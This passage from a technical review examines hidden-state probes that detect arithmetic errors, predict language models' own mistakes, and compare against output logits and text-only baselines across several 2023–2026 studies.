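The value at layer 0 does not support this. A token's hidden state at layer 0 depends only on the token itself. If every prompt ends with the same token, as prompts in a fixed chat format usually do, the clean and corrupted prompts have identical hidden states at that token. The AUROC must then be 0.5, no matter how obvious the error is from the earlier words.

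The rise in layer 1 involves computation, but that may be only copying. One attention head could carry information about the changed number to the last token without checking the arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues use such a head in their proof that a difference anywhere in a prompt can reach the final position.

Another of Goel and colleagues' results makes copying more plausible. When they averaged the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B over the whole prompt, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. At that layer no token has yet received information from any other, so the average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains and how often. The result therefore can't be due to later tokens having already taken in the error, which is how Goel and colleagues explain it. The probe is in effect a text-only baseline, and it performs about as well as the probe on the last token at layer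 1, where the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91.

The words alone could reveal a wrong result if it is an unusual number. The program drew its numbers from fixed lists, so correct results may often have been familiar or round numbers, while adding 1 or multiplying by 10 would produce unusual ones. A probe could learn that cue from four types of error and apply it to the fifth, so the transfer results do not rule it out. A text classifier tested on the same held-out types would show how much of the transfer the cue could explain.

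The improvement from about 0.9 to 0.99 in later layers is better evidence that the model computes something about the error. The probe worked best 39 percent of the way through Llama-3.2-3B and 64 percent of the way through the standard Qwen3-4B. The digit-matching attention heads described in *The Validation Gap* are also in the lower and middle layers, and a few of them can largely control error detection in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Goel and colleagues' probe might be relying on the output of similar heads, but they did not examine individual heads.

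### Why the same probe could not predict failure

Much of the contrast between detection and failure prediction, which Goel and colleagues regard as their central finding, follows from how they trained the probe. During training, every corrupted problem had the label 1, whether or not the model recovered. A perfect detector would therefore give all corrupted problems the same score, and its AUROC for failure would be 0.5, because tied pairs count as half. As a probe gets better at detecting corruption, its scores become less useful for predicting failure. Testing whether the hidden states contain information about failure requires a probe trained on failures. Garg and Beck trained such a probe for damaged text, and it did better than chance.

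Probes can also learn to predict mistakes that a model makes on its own. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), probes predicted with more than 90 percent accuracy whether a model's arithmetic answer was correct. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 when predicting whether long solutions to hard problems were correct, which was only slightly better than a classifier that used features of the text.

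The small number of failures also makes the result uncertain. The percentages Goel and colleagues report for the models' answers are consistent with a test of 86 problems, of which the standard models solved between 20 and 27 without the error. The reported 4 to 8 percentage point fall in accuracy is then a net loss of three to seven problems. With 7 failures among 86 corrupted problems, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95 percent of repetitions, so a sample of this size could easily miss a moderately useful signal.

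Goel and colleagues also predicted that a high probe score over many steps would indicate failure better than a single high score. Neither indicated failure in any model, which is also what one would expect if nearly every corrupted step scores close to the maximum.

### Thinking mode

Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before it answers. Turning this mode on hardly changed the probe's AUROC, but the model's accuracy fell from 29.1 to 12.8 percent on clean problems and from 27.9 to 1.2 percent on corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

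The stable AUROC is unsurprising if the probe reads only the prompt, because the model processes the prompt before it starts to reason. Accuracy may have dropped simply because a length limit cut off the reasoning before the model reached an answer. In thinking mode, the replies to corrupted problems averaged only 89.5 tokens, whereas Subhnil and colleagues divided the same model's reasoning on harder problems into many steps of at least 400 tokens each. A length limit would also explain why accuracy more than halved on the clean problems.

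### Using the probe to trigger repairs

Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm and tried three responses when it went off:

- Reprompting told the model to check the earlier work.
- Replacing the prior step made the model write the suspect step again.
- Branching generated several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score.

Goel and colleagues report results for 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Reprompting changed no outcomes. Replacing the prior step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 correct answers wrong. Branching corrected 4 wrong answers and made 1 correct answer wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, branching corrected 4 and made none wrong. They favour branching because it rarely makes a correct answer wrong, although with Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the prior step had a larger net gain (5 answers) than branching (3).

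These numbers do not show that the probe was useful. It flagged 96 to 100 percent of the corrupted problems, so on these problems it did almost the same as flagging every one. Branching does use the probe to choose between versions, but a random choice among the same versions might have corrected a similar number of answers. Because the gains were only three or four answers, comparing the probe with random choice would require many more problems.

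Replacing the prior step also reduced the alarm rate to between 32 and 39 percent without a matching gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that what the probe detects does not directly cause the wrong answers. But the models failed most of these problems even without an injected error, and they could make a new mistake when they rewrote the step, so removing the original error would have had a limited effect on accuracy whatever its role.

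### What a successful probe supports

Goel and colleagues' probe supports the claim that hidden states vary systematically with the injected error, in a way that a linear classifier can detect. This holds for new problems and, with some reservations about the wording, for new types of error. The result does not show that the model checked the arithmetic, because the average of the words in the prompt already gives an AUROC of about 0.91. It also does not show that later layers use the difference, which only an intervention can test.

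Researchers could test the stronger claim with a better set of problems. They could cross the sums as in the table of four, so that every number appears equally often in correct and wrong sums, and wrong results are too small as often as they are too large. A probe could not then succeed by adding up weights for the individual numbers. If it still succeeded at a token after the sum, that would be good evidence that the model had compared the numbers.

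Errors of fact can also help test whether a probe detects more than wording. The mistake in "17 + 25 = 43" can be found from the text alone, but to detect a wrong birthplace for a scientist, the model must draw on its memory of the correct one. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on LLaMA-3-8B detect conflicts between a document and the model's memory with an accuracy that peaks at about 80 percent in the middle layers. If a classifier given only the text could not match that accuracy, the result would be stronger evidence that the model registers errors than a near-perfect probe score on arithmetic.

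## Probes trained to predict the model's own mistakes

To train a probe on a model's own mistakes, researchers have the model answer many questions and label its hidden states by whether each answer was wrong. They don't need to inject errors or have a clean copy.

The label for these probes depends on the model's answer as well as on the text. If someone asks whether "17 + 25 = 43" is correct and the model answers NO, the text contains an error but the model has not made one, so a probe for injected errors should flag this case but a probe for the model's own mistakes should not. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes this distinction for computer code, with one probe for whether a program is correct and another for whether the model's verdict on it is correct.

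A probe trained on the new label can succeed without responding to any mistake. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly but only 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that only recognised hard questions would predict wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but could not tell right answers from wrong ones among questions of equal difficulty. A probe could also rely on the topic, for example if the model is weak in chemistry, or on the style of the answer, for example if wrong answers tend to be longer.

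### Three explanations for a good score

A high AUROC may mean that the model has computed the right answer but does not write it, that its hidden states reflect doubt between several answers, or that they reflect how hard the question is. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

| Explanation | What the probe reads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right answer | Information about the correct answer that the output does not reflect | Decode the correct answer itself, or let the probe rank several answers to the same question |
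| The model registers doubt | Signs that several answers are competing | Test the probe on wrong answers that the model repeats every time |
| The question is hard | Features of the question that often lead to mistakes | Compare only questions of equal difficulty, and measure how well the question alone predicts mistakes |

Ranking answers to the same question is useful because they share the same difficulty and topic. If a model repeats a wrong answer every time, there is little sign of doubt for a probe to detect, so a probe that still flags the answer is probably detecting something else.

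### From true statements to exact answers

The claim that models know more than they show owes much to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell from a model's hidden state whether a statement was true, whether the model had read the statement or generated it. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used two models with about 7 billion parameters, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The classifier therefore could not succeed just by memorising which statements in its training topics were true. But its labels recorded only whether a statement was true, not whether the model knew that a false statement was false, which lying requires.

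Later work found the signal less general than this test suggested. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that such classifiers often fail on new kinds of statements, although its own classifier separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retests Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of the statements and concludes that the models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

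Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied models' own answers and argued that researchers had been reading the wrong token, usually the last one of the question or the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word "Hartford" determines whether the reply is right. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them in each reply. The table gives the AUROC for two of their four models on trivia and mathematics questions.

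| What the score uses | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Best method without a trained probe | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A probe at the end of the question can only predict a mistake, because the model has not answered yet. On trivia, it does nearly as well as a probe at the exact answer, and question difficulty could explain much of both scores. On mathematics, the AUROC is at least 0.20 higher at the exact answer than at the end of the question, which is better evidence that the probe uses something about the answer itself.

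The probes rarely transferred to other tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the scoring was lenient because it counted 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal was reversed. Even with this scoring, the transferred probes usually did no better than a simple score based on the model's output. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions that both require recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several skill-specific notions of truth. But probes that had learned what makes a question hard in one task would also fail in another, so the lack of transfer does not show that the probes had found any notion of truth.

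### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the model's hidden states to recognise patterns in those answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The probes therefore detected varied answers much better than repeated mistakes, which would be expected if they mainly respond to uncertainty.

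For each question, Orgad and colleagues also selected whichever of the model's 30 answers the error probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. These groups included questions on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but had given the right one at least once. This result is harder to explain if the probe detects only the model's doubt or the question's difficulty.

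Some of this gain comes from how they grouped the questions. If the most common answer is wrong, any method that often picks another answer has an advantage. The rise in overall accuracy is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the grouping. The probe compared answers to the same question, so it must have used something that differed between them. This could be information about which answer is correct, or a difference in style, for example if the model's correct answers tend to be more specific.

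### Reading the correct sum before a wrong answer

Arithmetic allows a more direct test because researchers can try to decode the correct answer itself. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums such as "327 + 471 =" with results below 1,000. They read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and all but one of its 3,329 wrong results had the wrong hundreds digit, so the probes only had to predict that digit.

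In the later layers, the hidden states for different digits lay roughly on a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. One type of probe makes use of this. It calculates two weighted sums of the hidden state, treats them as coordinates in a plane, and converts the angle θ of that point, in radians, into a digit:

digit = 10 × θ ÷ 2π

Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so an angle of 252 degrees means 7. A logistic regression with separate weights for each digit and a small neural network worked about as well, but a probe that had to produce the digit as a single weighted sum failed.

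Sun and colleagues trained each type of probe twice on the same hidden states, once to predict the digit the model was about to write (the output probe) and once to predict the correct digit (the correct-answer probe). The model's answers were wrong for about half of the 800 sums. In the last layers, the output probe was right about 92 percent of the time and the correct-answer probe more than 90 percent. A probe that only repeated the model's digit would have matched the correct one about half the time, so the hidden states must contain further information about the correct result.

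But the correct-answer probe might have done the addition itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes on layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added. These probes were right 88 to 100 percent of the time, so a probe that had learned to add should have found the correct result at layer 5. However, probes could not read the correct result reliably until much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that the model's remaining layers may be unable to do the same.

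The two probes together make an error detector, which flags the coming answer as wrong when they disagree, for example when the output probe gives 7 and the correct-answer probe gives 6. This rule was right more than 90 percent of the time, and so were most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues trained directly on whether the answer was correct. All of them were close to chance in the early layers, even though the two numbers in the sum were already readable there. This makes it less likely that the detectors simply recognised hard sums.

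The accuracy figure would mean much less in ordinary use, because the model gets only about 1 percent of these sums wrong. Among 10,000 sums, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time on both correct and wrong answers would catch 99 of the 104 errors but also flag 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would point to a real error.

#### Word problems and second attempts

Sun and colleagues then tested detectors on word problems that required only addition, in which the model wrote each step as an equation. In one problem, the model added four quantities of flour and got 2,745 pounds instead of 2,645. Detectors trained only on isolated sums were right about 85 percent of the time on these steps, nearly as often as detectors trained on the word problems. When the model wrote its steps in ordinary prose, the best detector was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent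 for guessing.

The transfer result is more convincing because of how Sun and colleagues chose the steps. They took the first equation from each solution without errors and the first wrong equation, which could come later, from each solution with errors. A detector trained on these steps might learn that later equations are more often wrong, which a detector trained on isolated sums could not have learned.

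Finally, they used a detector to prompt second attempts. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, 178 of them wrong and 22 correct. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and let the model redo the calculation. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8 percent) and got none of the 22 correct steps wrong on the second attempt.

This is weak evidence that the detector is useful for repair. With only 22 correct steps, the true rate of spoiled answers could still be over 10 percent. If that rate is close to zero, asking the model to redo every step would do little harm, and the detector would mainly save computing time. The small number of corrections also shows that a model often gets a sum wrong again even when a probe detects the error and a message draws attention to it.

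### Mistakes that follow from a mistaken state

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the hidden states contained information about the correct answer, but in other cases the hidden states themselves are wrong. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The models' most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before they had worked out the values it depends on. In the folder problem, this would mean starting on the total price before working out the number of folders.

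The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a given quantity was ready, meaning that the solution had already established everything that quantity depends on. To specify the quantity, they added its name to the text and read the hidden state after it. Across all quantities, the probe was right about 99 percent of the time. But for the first quantity that a model calculated too early, the probe correctly returned "not ready" in only 57 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the type of problem.

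In the remaining cases, the hidden state indicated that the quantity was ready when it was not. The wrong step was consistent with this earlier error, so the model had not detected a mistake and then ignored it. A detector based on this probe would miss these errors, because the probe also returns "ready" before correct steps. Only someone who knows how the quantities depend on one another can tell that the reading is false.

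Similarly, when a model calculated a quantity that the answer did not require, a probe for whether the quantity was necessary usually classified it as necessary. Ye, Xu and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from errors in the model's internal planning rather than from randomness in word choice.

A second part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) emphasises the cases in which the probe returned "not ready", about 60 percent of the mistakes. It calls this "regret" because the hidden state reflects the problem once the model has named the wrong quantity. Letting the model go back and rewrite a sentence whenever the probe returned "not ready" improved its accuracy. The hidden state accompanying the same type of mistake can therefore either help to correct it or contain the error itself.

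### Errors that a model repeats every time

If probes mostly detect the model's uncertainty, they should do worse on mistakes the model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. They trained probes on equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors, each paired with the same number of correct answers.

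In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the probes detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 and self-consistent errors with 0.75 to 0.86. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, the AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.69 to 0.79. Doubt therefore seems to account for only part of the probes' success, although question difficulty could contribute to the rest.

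Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama series, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models grew, while varying errors became much rarer.

Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the question and the first model's answer, then combining probes on both models' hidden states. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

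Using a second model also tests whether a model has special access to its own mistakes. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter model given the same answers reached 0.81. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.87, and the best combination did not use the first model's hidden states. In this test, the probe on the model's own states appears to have detected little that could not be detected by running another model on the question and answer.

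### Separating mistakes from hard questions

Some studies try to remove the effect of difficulty from the hidden states. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, which solved 40 percent at the first attempt. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881 before the model had written any code.

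Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore estimated how each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state varied with prompt length, subtracted that variation and retrained the probe. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the result.

But prompt length is only a rough sign of difficulty. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard levels, and Di Cicco did not test the probe within a single level. A probe might therefore do well by recognising the level, like the one in the example of easy and hard questions. The programs also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the probe might have picked out tasks that need a long program.

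In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave a set of cards describing items to models that process images and text, and asked for a selection that met several conditions, such as a budget and a weight limit. More cards made the task much harder, so as a stricter control they trained separate probes for each number of cards. With eight cards, probes predicted whether the answer would be valid with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.61. Probes for whether a particular card belonged to the correct selection reached 0.69 to 0.73.

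At a fixed difficulty, the probes read parts of the solution better than they predicted mistakes. Neither result is conclusive. The models solved only 6 to 13 percent of the 400 problems with eight cards, so the probes had few correct answers to learn from. A probe could also identify some of the right cards because they were cheap and light, even if the model had not solved the problem.

Subhnil and colleagues used a probe to predict whether long mathematical solutions were wrong. When they removed the effects of five variables from the probe's scores, including problem difficulty and solution length, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to about 0.73 for Qwen3-4B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. These variables therefore explain part of the probe's success, but a moderate signal remains.

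### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe that predicts a wrong final answer does not show where the solution went wrong. To find out, Subhnil and colleagues stopped wrong solutions at various points and let the model continue several times from each. If at most about one in ten continuations from a point and from every later point succeeded, they treated the solution as beyond recovery there. This divided the wrong solutions into three groups:

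- The problem was beyond the model from the start.
- One step made an otherwise recoverable solution fail.
- The solution remained recoverable to the end, so another attempt might have succeeded.

A failure counted as missed if the probe gave the wrong solution at least a 50 percent chance of being right. For Qwen3-8B, the probe missed 80 percent of the failures on problems beyond the model's ability, 81 percent of those caused by a single step and 47 percent of those that remained recoverable. If the probe had mainly measured difficulty, failures on problems beyond the model's ability should have been the easiest to flag. The pattern fits better with the probe detecting doubt, because a solution that could still turn out right or wrong is more likely to contain signs of doubt.

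However, the pattern depends on the probe. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, labelling wrong solutions with the success rates of the continuations. It gave lower scores to solutions ruined by a single step than to recoverable ones, the reverse of the original order. The original probe's failures therefore do not show that the hidden states lack the information. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the change of labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

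Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to locate the decisive step in complete solutions by Qwen3-4B. They compared it with a rule that ignores the hidden states and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. The rule is a strong baseline because the decisive step typically comes about 70 percent of the way through. The rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9 percent of 2,289 solutions, and the probe in 46.3 percent. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs.

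The hidden states may still contain the location of the decisive step. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, though only with one of two training methods. Subhnil and colleagues identified each decisive step from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so some labels are probably wrong, and even a perfect probe could not have matched them all. For about half of the solutions, they also took the hidden state for the final step from a token in an earlier step.

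## Comparing probes with the model's own output probabilities

Before a model writes YES or NO, it computes a logit for each word, and those two numbers may already separate the correct cases from the incorrect ones. Researchers who compare a probe only with the written answers would miss this, and if the probe is right more often, they may wrongly conclude that the hidden states contain knowledge that the output lacks.

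Suppose a model judges four conclusions, two valid and two invalid, and answers YES whenever its logit margin (YES minus NO) is above zero.

| Conclusion | Logit margin | Answer | Margin − 4.75 | Answer with the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | YES | 1.25 | YES |
| Valid | 5.5 | YES | 0.75 | YES |
| Invalid | 4 | YES | −0.75 | NO |
| Invalid | 3.5 | YES | −1.25 | NO |

The model answers YES every time, so its accuracy is 50 percent. It also looks confident, because even a margin of 3.5 means YES is about 33 times as probable as NO. Yet both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the margin's AUROC is 1. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.75 makes all four answers correct. A probe with an AUROC of 1 would look far better than the model's answers, but it would separate valid from invalid conclusions no better than the margins already do.

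The threshold offset is the distance between the average margin and the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the margins. Here the average is 4.75 and the standard deviation is 1.03, so the offset is about 4.6.

### A wrong threshold, a wrong direction or no information

The margin is a kind of linear probe on the final hidden state. Its weights are the difference between the unembedding's weights for YES and NO, so they come from the model's training. Its threshold is always 0. Researchers who train a probe on labelled examples can find better weights, a better threshold or both.

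Villuri and colleagues use this to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance. The two-number hidden states from the earlier example can illustrate these reasons if (100, 1) now represents valid conclusions and (100, −1) invalid ones.

- **Miscalibrated:** if the margin's weights are 0.05 and 1, the margins are 6 and 4. The model always answers YES, but a threshold of 5 would separate the two cases.
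- **Concealed:** if the weights are 0.05 and 0, the margin is 5 in both cases. No threshold can help, but a probe that uses the second number separates them perfectly.
- **Absent:** if the hidden state is (100, 1) for both kinds of conclusion, neither the margin nor a probe can separate them.

The AUROCs of the margin and the probe distinguish these regimes. A high AUROC for the margin suggests miscalibration, while an AUROC near 0.5 for the margin and a high one for the probe suggest concealment. If both are near 0.5, the information is absent, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. "Concealed" does not imply that the model intends to hide anything, and a model can show some miscalibration and some concealment on the same task.

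### How much a single number repairs

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions it was given to judge. Villuri and colleagues built the test from 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out for 20 topics. Each of the 600 invalid conclusions differs from a valid one by a single edit, which in 527 cases reverses a statement.

They trained the probe on 29 patterns, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every pattern. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 and the margin's was 0.887. The threshold offset was 4.6 standard deviations, the same as in the example with four conclusions. They then fitted a single new threshold, again leaving out the pattern they were testing, and accuracy rose from 50 percent for the model's own answers to 81 percent. The probe's accuracy was 89.8 percent, so the new threshold closed 31 points of the 39.8-point gap.

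This repair does not require labels. Half of the conclusions were valid, so Villuri and colleagues could use the median margin as the threshold, which also gave 81 percent. But someone checking real arguments would not know what share is valid.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes another method, which needs neither labels nor that share. It estimates a model's bias towards certain answers by giving it an input without content, such as "N/A". This method was only 55.9 percent accurate on the logic task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) offers a possible explanation. When a task compares two texts and both are "N/A", the model may treat one as following from the other because they match, which distorts the bias estimate.

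Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the new threshold. They reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, but the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have shifted the margins towards zero without making the model much better at logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margins came close to that accuracy, so the written reasoning probably added some computation.

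The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a model with a large enough offset gives the same answer every time. A more informative result is that accuracy varied two to eight times as much between prompts as the margin's AUROC did.

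In another 30 combinations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's margin was 0.03, so the margin was almost always higher for invalid conclusions than for valid ones. Changing the threshold would not correct this reversed ranking, but swapping the meanings of the two letters when reading the answers would.

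The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations towards YES before its instruction training, so training models to please users probably does not fully explain the bias.

### Larger models

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
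| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the two larger models, the threshold is already in roughly the right place, and the probe's advantage over the margin shrinks to about 0.01. The 8B model's free replies are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. Researchers who compared a probe only with these replies could mistake a formatting problem for hidden knowledge.

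### Separating logic from plausibility

A probe might do well on these trials without any information about the logic, because a conclusion with an added "not" can sound implausible on its own. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.817. It was 0.828 with the premises of a different argument and 0.962 with the original premises.

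Some invalid conclusions keep the same words but swap two roles, as when "the nurse called the doctor" becomes "the doctor called the nurse". On these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This is good evidence that the model computes something about whether the conclusion follows, although there were only 46 such conclusions. On the full set, plausibility probably accounts for much of the probe's score and may contribute to the margin's score too.

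The maze task, in which the model judges where an ant has ended up on a grid, rules out this shortcut. Every wrong position is the true end of another path, so a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500, which is chance. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On long paths, of four to six moves, both the margin and the probe scored near chance, which is close to the absent regime. The gap between them is therefore not large on every task.

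On paths of two or three moves, however, the AUROC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. Both scores are modest, but the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. The results on the logic task support this conclusion much better than the results on short paths do.

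### When the model writes its own answer

Villuri and colleagues also let models write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict whether these were correct. Their baseline used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When correctness was labelled by keyword matching, the AUROC on new material was 0.870 for the visible features and 0.856 for the probe. When two language models judged correctness instead, the AUROC on the 4B model's answers was 0.12 to 0.13 higher for the visible features than for the probe, for example 0.947 compared with 0.818.

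The visible features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion. Keyword matching also depends on how an answer looks, so a probe that only detects appearance can seem to predict correctness. Under the strictest labels, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7 percent with keyword matching to 5.5 percent with the judges.

These results do not show that the hidden states lack information about correctness. Visible features would probably be much less useful for short factual answers, because a wrong city name looks much like a right one.

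### What hidden states add to other information

Two separate AUROC values do not show what hidden states add to the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured the incremental value of hidden states, much as conditional probing does:

gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer itself, its form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, including token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each kind, combined the classifiers' scores, and then added a probe's score.

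They tested this on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, a recall task, a model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it includes a number that does not exist. In the second, the model answers multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Output information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
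| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states score higher on recall than on multiple choice, but they improve on the baseline much less on recall because the baseline is already close to a perfect score. The catalogue number alone gives an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen2.5-7B. Many numbers appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can learn which ones are invented. Each of the four gains is about 14 to 17 percent of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. With a different way of reading the hidden states, Qwen2.5-7B's gain on recall rose to 0.004, or about 39 percent of that distance.

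A weak baseline can make hidden states look much more valuable. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation signals from Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice baseline, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568 and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the combined system became worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.849 to 0.825. For Llama-3.1-8B, which usually explains its choice, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline left out the explanation and 0.039 when it included it.

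Even this baseline could have been stronger. For Qwen2.5-7B on multiple choice, the generation signals alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly higher than all five kinds of information combined. The gain over those signals is 0.023.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) also found that a probe's advantage depended on the baseline. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic problems, before any answer appeared, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. On a second set of problems, Kirin added simple features of the question to the baseline. The hidden states then added only about 0.05, and the sample was too small to rule out that they added nothing.

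Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, so question difficulty did not fully explain its performance. But another language model, trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens of text, did about as well. Much of the signal was therefore available in the text, even though the token probabilities did not capture it.

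### A larger gap for facts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a much larger difference between hidden states and output probabilities. They measure knowledge by how well a score ranks the possible answers to a single question:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

This works like an AUROC for a single question, so the question's difficulty and any threshold offset shared by its answers can't affect the result.

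They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They then compared a probe with three scores based on the output:

- the probability of writing the answer
- the same probability adjusted for length
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it

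One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW is a tempting wrong answer because it makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B's scores ranked two correct and four incorrect answers, which form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
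| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
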